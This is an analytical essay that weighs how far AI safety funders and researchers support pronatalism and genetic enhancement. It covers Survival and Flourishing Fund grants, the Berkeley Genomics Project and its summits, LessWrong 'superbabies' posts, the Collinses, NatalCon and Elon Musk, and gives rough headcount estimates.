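One of the recommenders is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI researcher who now works to advance reproductive genetics. He considers it the technical route most likely to produce people of exceptional intelligence, and he is sceptical of most others, including editing the genes of adult brains. He has little interest in projects that would at best make people slightly cleverer, which probably rules out the embryo tests now on sale. He cannot award grants by himself, but under the S-Process one keen recommender can be enough to win a project a substantial grant. It would therefore be surprising if the round gave nothing to reproductive genetics.

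The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* also required applicants to explain what they were doing to distribute the benefits equitably, and suggested consulting disability advocates or setting quotas for particular communities. The organisers had evidently thought about one of the main objections to enhancement, that it would mostly benefit the rich. The grants will make it easier to judge how much weight the recommenders gave to the answers.

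Applications closed on 8 July 2026, and SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November. As of 21 November, its grant list did not yet include any grants from this round.

### Stray grants or a programme

The earlier grants look like isolated decisions. They came from three rounds over about three years, each with its own panel, and the recipients competed with AI projects for the same money. Unlike those grants, the 2026 round has a budget, a call for applications, specialist recommenders and a published rationale, so SFF now has a programme for human enhancement in the ordinary sense of the word.

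The enhancement round is small, however, and SFF launched it alongside two others of the same planned size, for climate change and animal welfare, to diversify the organisations it funds. SFF described all three as ways to support work that might not have received funding in its earlier rounds. So SFF itself saw enhancement as a marginal interest until then.

If the three theme rounds keep to their budgets, enhancement will get between 3% and 5% of what SFF gives in 2026. If it gets the full $4 million and all of it goes to reproductive genetics, that money and the three earlier grants would together make up 2.6% of everything SFF has given since 2019. That is roughly twice the present share, but still far from a main purpose. A single round also would not show a lasting commitment to enhancement, since SFF's recommenders and procedures change from year to year.

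None of this makes SFF more pronatalist. Its only grant to a campaign devoted to raising birth rates was made in 2022, and its 2026 rounds had no theme for population or family size.

### What a shared funder proves

METR and Pronatalist.org both took Tallinn's money, but that is not enough to show that they are parts of one movement. By the same reasoning, groups on the side of the movement's critics would belong to it too. SFF's list includes $75,000 for ACM FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, where Timnit Gebru and her co-authors published their best-known criticism of large language models in 2021. SFF also recommended $178,000 for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates the algorithms of large platforms, and $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University.

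These three grants add up to $423,000, almost as much as Pronatalist.org received. The Signal Foundation got $1 million in 2024, more than any of the reproductive projects. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, co-founded the AI Now Institute and is a prominent critic of the focus on extinction risk from AI. The Cave Exploration Society also received $20,000 in 2022. If sharing a funder made METR part of a pronatalist movement, then Signal, FAccT and the Cave Exploration Society would be part of it too.

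The grant amounts don't show whether Tallinn believes more in fairness research or in enhancement. SFF set up a special track for fairness, and its Initiative Committee chose FAccT without needing an application, so the fairness grants could have been a concession to critics, while those for enhancement came from conviction. But AI Forensics won its grant in an ordinary round in 2023, as Pronatalist.org had done a year earlier, and the Fairness Track's recommenders directed $1.8 million in 2025 alone, about as much as the three reproductive grants combined.

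The list has more than 500 grants, so knowing that two recipients share this funder tells us almost nothing about how they are related. Better evidence would be a safety organisation passing money to an enhancement project, sharing staff with one, or changing its position to please a donor. It is reasonable to worry that groups that get much of their income from Tallinn may hesitate to criticise him. That could help explain a group's silence about Pronatalist.org, but a group with no interest in birth rates would be silent too.

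The grants do show that Tallinn, one of the main donors to AI safety, was willing to pay for a pronatalist campaign, for egg research that could make much stronger embryo selection possible, and later for a whole round on enhancement. At least one person with power in the field therefore supports such projects. His involvement is funding, the fourth of the five degrees.

But his influence over AI safety comes from his other grants, which are worth about 80 times as much. There is no sign that he made those grants depend on anyone's views about reproduction, and his choice to fund FAccT suggests that he didn't.

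### Other funders

SFF's grants are not typical of AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, has programmes that include AI, biosecurity, global health, farm animals and economic growth, but none for human enhancement or higher birth rates. If it supplies half of the field's philanthropic money and gives nothing to such projects, and every other funder gives them 1.2% of its money, as SFF did, they receive 0.6% of the field's total. This figure is rough, because Coefficient Giving could have made individual science grants with some bearing on reproduction that don't appear in its list of programmes.

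SFF's list also omits projects it funded indirectly through the Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism and mostly makes small grants for AI safety. That fund received about $2.8 million through SFF between 2021 and 2023 and passed it on to projects of its own choosing. If a tenth of that money had gone to reproductive genetics, SFF's share would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

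ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs for the readers of Astral Codex Ten, support projects in many fields, from medicine to animal welfare. A genetics award there would be evidence about the interests of Alexander and his readers, but much weaker evidence about AI safety funders, because most of his readers aren't involved in AI safety.

Some donors also give through Manifund, an open platform where they choose individual projects to support, many of them in AI safety. It lists a proposal by Benson-Tilsen for "accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses". Other people on the site are seeking money to present a paper on trust in medical AI, count citations of retracted papers and test whether a nasal spray reduces the need for sleep. A listing is evidence of donor support only if people have donated to the project.

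## The Berkeley Genomics Project and its summit

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is the clearest case of someone who belongs to both circles. He is a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI looking for ways to stop AI from destroying humanity. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that he wasn't smart enough to find one, and he doubts that anybody alive is. He has asked donors on Manifund to help him "make lots of geniuses". In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit unconnected with the university, to speed up germline engineering, by which he means embryo editing and other heritable genetic manipulation.

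### From alignment to embryos

Benson-Tilsen's appeal for donations to the Berkeley Genomics Project, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, gives reducing existential risk as the project's ultimate goal. He argues, much as MIRI does, that humanity should delay AGI until much smarter people can solve alignment, and he proposes germline engineering to produce them. He admits that enhancement could also increase the risk, and he wrote a companion essay on how. Rafe Kennedy, who gave the project $7,000, shared MIRI's old worry that smarter people might speed up AI more than safety. He guessed that John von Neumann was more intelligent than the founders of AI safety, but feared that von Neumann might have worked on making AI more capable.

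An organisation that exists to reduce existential risk from AI is part of the AI safety community even if all its work is in genetics. The Berkeley Genomics Project therefore reaches the fifth degree of involvement, in which enhancement is an organisation's aim, and its reasons come directly from AI safety. However, Benson-Tilsen told prospective attendees of his 2026 summit that reproductive genetics "is not for intelligence amplification, existential risk reduction, or anything about AGI". He believes the field should serve parents and their future children, because society has no right to use children as instruments, and that people worried about AI may join only if they put serving those families first. He may be sincere, but it is hard to rely on this principle when he also raises money by calling the technology humanity's best hope against AGI.

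The project is tiny. Benson-Tilsen runs it with a co-founder, Rachel Reid, who organises events. It publishes technical surveys and ethical arguments, and tries to bring scientists, investors and prospective parents together. Benson-Tilsen lived on his savings at first, and asked donors for up to two years' salary, plus money for contractors and events. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, a later appeal, he wrote that donors had given enough to keep it going, but conceded that it has neither the ability nor any plans to improve on established fields such as gene editing. When Mother Jones asked what would stop billionaire investors from taking over the technology, he said he had no great answer.

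### The summits at Lighthaven

The project's main event is the Reproductive Frontiers Summit. It first took place over three days in June 2025 at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, and drew around 100 people, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The organisers scheduled a second summit for 16–18 June 2026 at the same venue, but no attendance figure for it appears to be public.

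Participants in the 2025 summit could use what they heard but could not reveal who else was there, so outsiders can't count how many worked on AI safety. The publicly known participants came mostly from genetics and business.

| Background | Publicly known participants, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Genetics | George Church of Harvard, by video |
| Companies | Stephen Hsu, physicist and co-founder of Genomic Prediction; Max Berry, biologist and co-founder of Nucleostream |
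| Medicine | A fertility specialist with a practice in nearby San Ramon |
| Law and bioethics | Henry Greely of Stanford |
| AI safety | Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI |

This list is a poor sample of the audience, since speakers are easier to identify than other attendees, who may have included AI safety researchers. It does show that the programme was about biology, business and law. For 2026 the organisers advertised experts on polygenic prediction, embryo editing, lab-grown eggs, artificial wombs, and ethics and regulation, but did not advertise AI as a subject. They invited scientists, bioethicists, investors, philanthropists and parents.

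Not everyone at the summit was enthusiastic about editing babies. Greely had called He Jiankui's experiment "criminally reckless". Berry, at the other extreme, argued in his talk that embryo editing has almost no medical use, because couples can nearly always avoid a serious genetic disease by screening their embryos. He said its real purpose was enhancement. He guessed that 99% of the people in the room wanted a smarter baby, but parents can want that without having thought about AI.

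The summit also attracted people who worried possible supporters. Several participants told Undark that a pseudonymous blogger known for writing about race and intelligence had attended in 2025. Before the 2026 event, a forum user asked Benson-Tilsen whether discussion of racial differences would take it over. He replied that he would be eager to have a speaker on racism and reproductive genetics, but that he had had little success inviting one.

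Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, runs Lighthaven, so the venue is a real link to the Rationalists. Undark describes it as a sort of home base for them. However, Lightcone also rents it to outside groups, including the organisers of the forecasting conference Manifest, and Benson-Tilsen used ticket sales to help pay for the space. Renting him the venue shows that Lightcone was willing to have the summit there, which is toleration, the lowest of the five degrees. A free venue or a large discount would be closer to funding.

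### The "superbabies" posts

LessWrong's readers have shown more interest in enhancement than a room booking alone would indicate. The best-known post on the subject is *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), which the pseudonymous GeneSmith researched with a business partner. It estimates that choosing the best of 500 embryos would add only about 12 IQ points, while making 500 edits to a single embryo's genes would add about 50.

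Editing tools injected into an early embryo can make only a handful of changes before its cells multiply. The post therefore proposes editing stem cells, checking the result, repeating this many times, and finally turning the cells into an embryo. Scientists have grown mice from such cells, but nobody has shown that the whole procedure works in people. GeneSmith wanted $4 million for a test in monkeys and had raised about $100,000.

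The table gives the scores of the main posts, taken from GeneSmith's profile page and LessWrong's *Human Genetics* list of posts.

| Post | Author | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to have Polygenically Screened Children | GeneSmith | May 2023 | 376 | 128 |
| Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible | GeneSmith and a co-author | December 2023 | 475 | 212 |
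| Superbabies: Putting The Pieces Together | Sarah Constantin | July 2024 | 221 | 42 |
| How to Make Superbabies | GeneSmith and a co-author | February 2025 | 649 | 363 |
| Methods for strong human germline engineering | Benson-Tilsen | March 2025 | 149 | 29 |
| Notice of the 2025 summit | The organisers | May 2025 | 59 | 0 |
| The Practical Guide to Superbabies | GeneSmith | April 2026 | 217 | 67 |

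GeneSmith or Benson-Tilsen wrote five of the six posts on reproductive technology or genetic enhancement that have at least 100 points in LessWrong's list. Neither makes a living from AI safety research. GeneSmith is a software developer by training, used to work on embryo selection at Genomic Prediction, and describes running a start-up that develops gene editing. The 2025 post invited investors to get in touch before the company tried to raise $8 million.

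Many of the objections to *How to Make Superbabies* concerned the science. Commenters pointed out that studies linking genetic variants to IQ find correlations, so an editor might change a variant that is merely near the one that affects IQ. Others doubted that hundreds of small effects simply add up, because changing many variants that push the same feature of the brain in one direction could push it past the best value. One reader calculated that mistakes had inflated the estimated gains from editing by around 50%. GeneSmith accepted that corrections would lower the best-case estimate, and cut the estimated gain in life expectancy to a third of its original value after discovering an error.

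The ethical objections were often based on ideas from AI safety. GeneSmith had told a reader that personality is much harder to edit than intelligence. Another commenter replied that this sounded like AI development, in which people rush to make systems capable and put off making them safe. Another reader feared that a more intelligent kind of human might treat everyone else as humans treat animals. Others thought it was wrong to design children for a purpose, or asked what would happen if millions of parents used the technique and a terrible disease appeared when the children were 30.

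Commenters also complained about Yudkowsky's influence. One wrote that people seemed to defer to him on enhancement although he had explained little of his reasoning and had few strategic successes. These complaints are some evidence that his influence on the subject extends beyond MIRI, but also that Rationalists argue with him about it.

The 2026 post was much closer to consumer advice. It covered the embryo screening parents can already buy, and most of its readers discussed clinics, prices and egg freezing instead of AI. One moderator recommended it partly because they might use embryo selection themselves, but complained that a baby less clever than von Neumann wasn't a "superbaby". Benson-Tilsen objected that the word makes a child sound like a product.

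### What an upvote measures

On LessWrong, an ordinary vote from an established user counts for two points and a strong vote can count for several more, so a score of 649 points does not mean that 649 people agreed with GeneSmith. If the average vote was worth two points and nobody voted against the post, about 325 people voted for it.

A vote for a post also doesn't imply agreement with it. Readers vote for writing that they find interesting, well researched or worth arguing about. GeneSmith's essay on the insanity of mountain climbing has 302 points, more than the 2026 guide to embryo screening, but that doesn't show that mountaineering is a major interest of the LessWrong community. A reply about statistical problems in *How to Make Superbabies* received 154 points, and some readers probably voted for both posts.

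Posts that are already popular also attract more votes. A LessWrong moderator added the 2025 post to the site's curated list, which brings posts more readers, and in doing so called genetically enhanced humans their "best guess for how we achieve existential safety", perhaps helped by a coordinated slowdown of AI. This is much better evidence of agreement than an anonymous vote, but it comes from one person.

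Votes exaggerate support across the AI safety field even more, because the field overlaps only partly with LessWrong's readership. People who dislike the subject can skip the post without lowering its score. Voting is also free, so a high score doesn't show that readers would fund the work. Bootstrap Bio, a start-up whose founders made much the same argument about AI, closed for lack of money, according to Mother Jones. Companies fail for many reasons, but a field that saw enhancement as its main hope would probably have funded more of it.

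### Too late to help

A common objection is that enhanced children would grow up too late, and Benson-Tilsen's own estimates show how serious it is. He thinks strong germline engineering will probably be feasible within 5 to 20 years. Counting from 2025, the first children would be born between about 2030 and 2045. If they began serious research at 20 to 25, they would start contributing between 2050 and 2070.

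Even these dates could be optimistic. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated in 2025 that it would take "much more than a decade" just to understand the risks of embryo editing, although Berry told the summit that a well-funded team could implant an edited embryo within 12 to 24 months. Parents would also have to want the procedure, and some of the resulting children would prefer other careers, such as surgery or music.

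GeneSmith largely accepts the objection, and in the 2025 post gives a greater than 50% chance that AI will have taken over before the first such children grow up. The post's case for editing rests on perhaps 10–20% of possible futures, those where AGI takes a long time or a war or disaster delays it. GeneSmith expects editing to be the most important technology in the world in those futures, and thinks tens or hundreds of millions of dollars would be cheap for a backup plan. AI has advanced quickly since the post appeared, which makes the backup less likely to be ready in time.

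Benson-Tilsen expects more time. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning on humanity at around 20% by 2050. He also told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". The two statements are compatible if he thinks most of the danger comes after 2050, when the first enhanced researchers could be at work.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* asked whether supporting the project meant not expecting AGI within two decades. The reply was that supporters only had to be less than very confident that AGI would arrive by then. Benson-Tilsen has also argued that the field should divide its efforts between short and long timelines, and that even people who expect AGI soon should see some value in having smarter researchers a few years earlier.

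A made-up example shows how this last argument works. Suppose that enhanced researchers would end the danger 45 years from now, and that a donation could bring this forward to 40 years. The donation helps only if a catastrophe would otherwise happen during those five years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI's outcome, good or bad, will be settled before then. If it isn't, suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe in the five-year window, and a 50% chance that enhanced researchers could prevent it. The reduction in risk is

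0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or one percentage point.

With a 50% chance that the outcome is settled within 40 years, the reduction would be five points. Short timelines therefore shrink the benefit, but even a one-point reduction would still be enormous if the catastrophe were human extinction. But people and money are limited, and a researcher who expects AGI soon will usually believe that work on today's systems reduces the risk more.

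A pause in AI development would change this calculation. Kennedy, the donor who gave $7,000, thought the best hope was to stop developing AI for a long while, and saw enhancement as a good use of that time. Benson-Tilsen doubts that any ban would last forever, because theoretical research could continue quietly in universities. He therefore wants smarter people even if governments agree to stop.

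### Whether short timelines explain the lack of interest

Benson-Tilsen evidently thinks short AGI timelines put off many of the people he is trying to reach. When he invited forum readers to the 2026 summit, he predicted that many would wonder why they should care, with AGI coming so soon. The comments of his Manifund supporters fit this explanation. Of the about ten who commented on the project, four gave AI risk as a reason to support it, and all four imagined a future in which AGI comes late or people stop or delay it.

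Short timelines can't be the whole explanation. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 would also see no need for enhanced researchers if they believed today's researchers could solve alignment. Others may be put off by the ethics or the risk to their reputation, or know nothing about genetics. A survey could separate short timelines from these other reasons by asking whether people would support the project if they knew AGI was 40 years away.

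Belief in short AI timelines probably explains why many in the field don't work on enhancement, but it is weak evidence of how many would tolerate enhancement as a choice for parents.

### How many belong to both circles

Nobody has counted the people who work on AI safety and also publicly argue for, fund or work on germline enhancement. Three methods give a rough idea of the number.

| Method | Assumptions | Result |
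|---|---|---|
| Counting known people | Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares, plus the four donors who argued from AI risk if they all work on it | 3 to 7 |
| Extrapolating from the summit | 100 attendees, 40% of them motivated by AI risk, half of those working on it, and up to as many again who didn't attend | 20 to 40 |
| Extrapolating from votes | 325 voters, 22% of them in the alignment community | About 70 |

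Counting known people gives a minimum, because it misses everyone who hasn't written about the subject under their own name. The 40% used for the summit is the share of Manifund supporters who argued from AI risk. It is probably too high, since Manifund hosts many AI safety projects, while the summit was also for biologists, investors and parents. The assumption that half the people motivated by AI risk work on it is a guess.

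The 22% is the share of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong census who considered themselves full members of the alignment community. The resulting figure of 70 is an estimate of how many people in that community liked one post. Most of them have probably never promoted enhancement, but the estimate also leaves out supporters who didn't vote.

The most plausible estimate is therefore a few dozen active promoters. The full range, from 3 to 70, would be 0.1% to 6% of a field of 1,100 to 3,000 people. Many more may approve of enhancement without promoting it, but none of these methods can measure how many.

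The headcount understates their influence, since the few dozen include MIRI's president and a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 enhancement round. The Reproductive Frontiers Summit's organisers could easily improve the estimate by adding a question about attendees' work to their feedback form, which 27 people filled in after the 2025 event.

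## Simone and Malcolm Collins and the pronatalist movement

Simone and Malcolm Collins came to pronatalism from business, unlike Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI safety before turning to reproduction. Journalists usually choose the Collinses to represent technology-minded pronatalism. Their link to AI safety consists mainly of Jaan Tallinn's $482,000 grant to their campaign and Malcolm Collins's claim to belong to effective altruism.

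### How the Collinses became the usual example

Business Insider profiled the couple in November 2022, when they were in their mid-thirties and had three small children. They said that if every descendant had at least eight children for eleven generations, their family would outnumber humanity. The arithmetic is correct: 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population at the time. But the projection assumes that the descendants never have children with one another and that none drops out. The Collinses cite Scott Alexander's estimate that 80% of children leave Quiverfull, a movement of Christian families who reject birth control. At that rate, only 1.6 of every eight children would carry on the plan, and the eleventh generation would number 1.6¹¹, or about 176 people. The Collinses expect such losses to shrink, because the children who stay will pass on whatever inclined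 them to stay.

Other reporters soon sought them out. In their Austin Chronicle article *The Eugenic Circus Comes to Town*, Bingamon and Thompson (2023) called the Collinses thought leaders of the movement. By 2025 the couple had become its de facto spokespeople, according to a press report reposted as *We need more white babies* (2025). In The Bulwark's *Meet the Weirdos Making Pronatalism Look Like Racist Insanity*, a writer who sympathises with the cause argued that people who want to be the movement's poster couple probably shouldn't be.

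The Collinses have screened their embryos for genetic illnesses, depression, schizophrenia and predicted intelligence, but they don't present screening as a solution to low birth rates. Simone Collins told a reporter in 2025 that IVF was too expensive and cumbersome to "move the needle". In 2022 the couple rated several remedies for falling birth rates and gave government policy and better fertility medicine a low chance of success. They put more hope in artificial wombs and in new family cultures that make people want many children. They mentioned polygenic screening only as a side benefit of more people using IVF.

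Their most controversial claim is that values are partly inherited. They cite twin research that attributes about 40% of the variation in political affiliation to genes, and argue that people who support gay rights or women's education are having too few children to pass those views on. Malcolm Collins applied the argument to effective altruism on his EA Forum profile, warning that the movement was "liable to extinguish itself" by lowering the fertility of the kind of people who join it.

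An invented example shows how slow this process would be. Suppose that people's inclination to join effective altruism follows a bell curve, that 40% of the variation is genetic, and that parents average 0.1 standard deviations below their generation. The next generation would then average 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 standard deviations lower. If only people at least three standard deviations above the original average join, the pool of possible members would shrink by about 12% in one generation, or 30 years. Effective altruism is only about 15 years old, and nearly all its members joined as adults, so it could easily make up such a loss by recruiting.

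### A "long-time EA"

Malcolm Collins called himself "a long-time EA" who had only recently begun to post on the forum. He says he researched brain-computer interfaces, then worked in venture capital and private equity, ran a company with his wife, and founded a school with her. None of these jobs was in AI safety. He therefore has some claim to belong to effective altruism, since anyone can join by identifying as a member, but not to the AI safety community in the narrow sense.

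In 2022 the Collinses and a co-author proposed demographic collapse on the EA Forum as a new cause for effective altruists. They pointed out that if South Korea's fertility rate settled at 0.7 children per woman, every 100 Koreans would have 100 × 0.35³ = 4.3 great-grandchildren. They predicted that cities would go bankrupt and whole cultures would disappear, and guessed from personal experience that effective altruists had about as few children as Koreans. They also argued that the problem was unusually easy to solve, because a few committed families could make a large difference.

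Forum members disliked the post. Its score was −38 at one point, though the score doesn't show why. The sharpest critic objected to genetic determinism, homophobia and ethnonationalism in the post and said little about birth rates themselves. She thought worrying about whether the right people have children contradicts a core value of effective altruism, that everyone's life matters equally wherever they live.

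The Collinses replied that she had misread them. They said they feared a future hostile to gay people and wanted to preserve as many cultures as possible. They also complained that effective altruism was becoming preoccupied with "performative progressivism". One commenter defended them by distinguishing facts from values, arguing that a person can predict a population collapse without wanting anyone to force women to have children.

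Other readers thought AI made the subject irrelevant. One expected transformative AI in less than 20 years, which might automate many jobs and remove the need for a large workforce. Bingamon and Thompson cite demographers who expect the world's population to peak between the 2060s and the 2080s. On that reader's timeline, AI would transform the economy decades before the decline began. This is a reason for people in AI safety to care less than others about birth rates. The Collinses answered that one could use the same argument to dismiss almost any problem, including climate change.

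### The warning about a takeover

The Business Insider profile caused a second dispute. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruism lost one of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried. On 12 November Simone Collins wrote in a text message that "our faction", which she described as more conservative and pronatalist, was now 100 times more likely to become a dominant one in effective altruism. A forum member posted the article to warn that pronatalists might use effective altruism or longtermism for their own ends. He wanted nothing to do with people focused on genetic improvement and low birth rates in "Western Civilization", and asked leading effective altruists to dissociate themselves from the faction.

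The warning drew many downvotes at first but ended up with 34 points and 25 comments. Some of the disagreement was about whether to issue warnings at all. One member feared that the post would make it politically unacceptable to explore pronatalists' arguments. The author replied that he would also warn about a well-funded faction of flat-earthers without first debating the shape of the earth.

Some commenters were sympathetic to pronatalism. One, a self-described longtermist, strongly endorsed it, but he rejected the fear that low birth rates would end civilisation and didn't think raising them was a particularly effective way to improve the future. Another had children, wanted more, and thought it a real problem that many people have fewer than they would like. But she called the plan for each descendant to have eight children ridiculous and wanted effective altruists to ignore such poor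 reasoning. A regular listener to the Collinses' podcast later wrote that he had once been strongly pronatalist but was having doubts because additional people would eat factory-farmed meat.

These comments show that some effective altruists like the general idea of pronatalism, and that several of those reject the Collinses' version. The comments come from a few dozen people who chose to write, so they aren't a measure of how common pronatalism is in effective altruism.

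The takeover doesn't appear to have happened. After the Collinses discussed birth rates on a May 2023 podcast episode, *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (Greenberg, 2023), a listener was still asking on the forum, *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area?* A later post, *Demographic Decline as an X-Risk Amplifier*, argued that shrinking populations could worsen other threats to humanity, and was presented as filling a significant gap in the movement's discussions, which a dominant faction would not have left. Malcolm Collins's forum profile at one point had a total score of 6 (Collins), less than a fifth of the score for the warning about him.

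Concern about falling populations also has a more respectable source within effective altruism. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, argued that fewer people would mean fewer researchers and might halt technological progress. He mentioned cloning or genetically engineering exceptional scientists as possible remedies, though he added that society's decision not to clone people might well be for the best. He also considered technological breakthroughs that would reduce the need for human researchers, and many people in AI safety expect AI to be such a breakthrough. He has not explicitly endorsed pronatalism.

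### The Collinses on AI risk

The Collinses accept that AI could make their cause pointless. In their 2022 proposal, they wrote that demographic collapse will not matter if nobody solves the alignment problem, and that a benevolent superintelligence might make it irrelevant too. *Malcolm Collins's Shortform* on LessWrong recommended the proposal to anyone who wanted to explain why collapsing birth rates matter "assuming we solve AI alignment". A reader replied that long-term problems are worth worrying about mainly in futures where advanced AI comes late. GeneSmith defends embryo editing similarly, as a backup plan for those futures.

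The Collinses can take alignment seriously without wanting to slow AI down, and their more recent comments suggest little sympathy for opponents of the technology. In *Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?*, they call the anti-AI movement "Woke 3.0" and describe it as performative and angry. Their target was the online left, so the remark is weak evidence of what they think of safety researchers or of a pause. They also have a commercial interest in AI. The notes to an episode of their podcast, *Based Camp*, about OpenAI's policy proposals promote their own product, Reality Fabricator, as an example of AI agents that could replace entire workforces. The same episode covered cyber and biological threats, so they don't ignore the dangers, but discussing AI risk on a podcast is very different from working to reduce it.

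They treated AI differently when they addressed fellow pronatalists. In their talk at the movement's first conference, transcribed in Collins and Collins (2023), they mentioned AI only as a rival to marriage, saying that their sons might one day prefer simulated wives who are always kind. They didn't mention extinction or alignment. They urged the audience to build cultures that their grandchildren would want to join, and predicted that the few groups with both advanced technology and many children would take humanity to the stars.

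### NatalCon and its alliances

That conference was the Natal Conference, or NatalCon, which the former data scientist Kevin Dolan organised in Austin, Texas, in December 2023. A Politico report, excerpted in REDEF's *The Far Right's Campaign to Explode the Population*, put attendance at about a hundred. The second, in March 2025, drew around 200 people. Tickets cost $1,000 and sold out, according to *How Did Having Babies Become Right-Wing?* (Kearns, 2025). It is unclear whether a third took place in 2026.

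Dolan advertised the first conference on his blog, extradeadjcb, as having no political or ideological goal beyond "a world in which our children can have children". But Bingamon and Thompson reported that he had told a podcast earlier that year that the pronatalist and eugenic positions were "very much aligned". They also found that the conservative Claremont Institute was heavily represented among the 16 speakers, and that none of the speakers was an academic who studies birth rates.

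The crowd in 2025 included both churchgoing conservatives and Silicon Valley technologists, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The NPR reporter Lisa Hagen estimated that 95% of attendees were men (Carolina Population Center's *What's Behind the Pronatalist Movement to Boost the Birth Rate?*). Four female speakers had dropped out because they were pregnant or caring for a sick child.

In a report broadcast by KTTZ (2025), Hagen contrasted the pronatalist movement's "tech camp", which includes the Collinses and Elon Musk and sees IVF and AI as ways to maximise human potential, with religious traditionalists who believe in strict gender roles. The groups disagree about IVF, genetic engineering and the rehabilitation of eugenics, as Rhode Island PBS's *They Say They Want Americans to Have More Babies* also found. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem*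 (2026), the legal scholar Michelle Oberman calls the movement an alliance of convenience between technology magnates and far-right religious conservatives. She argues that its agenda has so far been little more than an attempt to reduce contraceptive use. That description doesn't fit the Collinses well, since they told the 2023 conference they would rather make people want children than sabotage contraceptives.

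Speakers at NatalCon disagreed about embryo selection. The economist Bryan Caplan defended it in *Reflections on Natal-Con* (2025), arguing that anyone who supports abortion rights has no grounds to object. He reported that the Catholic writer Peachy Keenan told the audience that almost none of them would exist if their parents could have screened embryos. The Catholic economist Catherine Pakaluk expects religious communities to raise birth rates more than policy can (Catholic News Agency's *Catholic perspectives set to weigh in at upcoming natalism conference*). Attending NatalCon is therefore poor evidence that someone supports genetic selection.

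Family-policy groups are one indirect link between the pronatalist movement and AI safety's funders. Lyman Stone, who spoke at the 2025 conference, works for the Institute for Family Studies, which has received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the institute has not embraced the whole movement. It published *The Pro-Baby Coalition of the Far Right*, which described the conference as an odd gathering of far-right figures, traditionalist Christians and Silicon Valley representatives.

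### How many speakers work in AI safety

Bingamon and Thompson identify about ten people on the 2023 programme. For 2025, Caplan's account and a list by Daily Citizen, the news site of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, together give 15 names. The Barbed Wire (2025) adds the founder of a start-up that offers IQ screening of embryos. Two people appeared in both years, so the total is about 24 people.

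| Main background | Known participants on the two programmes |
|---|---|
| Conservative media, politics and activism | 10 |
| Economics, demography and family research | 6 |
| Writing about genetics and heredity | 3 |
| Pronatalist campaigning, including the Collinses | 3 |
| Embryo-testing business | 1 |
| Classics | 1 |
| AI safety | 0 |

The economist Robin Hanson, who moderated a debate and hosted the singles' mixer in 2025, is the closest to an exception. Yudkowsky wrote many of his early essays for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, before starting LessWrong. Hanson has argued about AI for years, mostly against Yudkowsky's view that it could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. He is part of the Rationalists' history, but he is not an AI safety worker.

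The count is incomplete, since about six speakers from 2023 and an unknown number from 2025 are missing. One or two of them could work in AI safety. But the programme was broad enough to include a talk on Spartan mating customs, so if the two causes formed a single movement, people who work in AI safety would probably have been easy to find among the speakers.

Conservatives and AI safety campaigners do sometimes come together over AI itself. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who posts on the EA Forum, told the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon, a different event from NatalCon) that AI developers were betraying the human species. He has also written that he isn't opposed to polygenic screening. But he wanted religious conservatives as allies against the AI industry, which doesn't require agreement about embryos or birth rates.

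### Elon Musk

Musk is harder to classify than the Collinses because he has been important to both pronatalism and AI safety. He doesn't call himself a pronatalist, but he has said that civilisation will crumble if people don't have more children, and he had ten by 2023. An anonymous former associate told Business Insider that Musk wanted all the rich men he knew to have as many children as possible. His public calls for higher birth rates reach a far larger audience than the Collinses' do.

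The case for counting Elon Musk in the AI safety community rests on his funding and public support for its causes. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, a large sum for the field at the time. That year he also helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit meant to develop AI safely. He had already invested in DeepMind, partly to monitor its work. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, and in 2024 he supported a Californian bill, opposed by OpenAI, that would have required safety precautions for the largest models.

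The case against counting Musk as part of the AI safety community is that he now runs one of the companies it worries about. He incorporated xAI about two weeks before the pause letter came out and launched it publicly that July. In 2025, safety researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for releasing a powerful model without publishing the usual safety documentation. A person can build AI and sincerely fear it, as the founders of Anthropic say they do. But a definition that includes Musk because he has warned about AI and employs some safety staff would also include Sam Altman for the same reasons. Musk's old donations don't settle the matter either, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give more than six times his $10 million in its main round of 2026 alone.

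Musk is therefore best described as a former major funder of AI safety who now heads an AI company, which puts him outside the community in the narrow sense. Someone who gives more weight to his warnings and his support for regulation could reasonably disagree. The table shows how much the answer depends on whether he is counted. It uses the Center for Genetics and Society's judgement that Musk and the Collinses are the new movement's most visible members. The donors in the last row are Tallinn, Moskovitz and Buterin, plus Musk if he is counted.

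| Measure | Musk excluded | Musk included |
|---|---|---|
| These three pronatalists as a share of 1,100 to 3,000 safety workers | 0% | 0.03% to 0.09% |
| Most visible pronatalists who belong to AI safety | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
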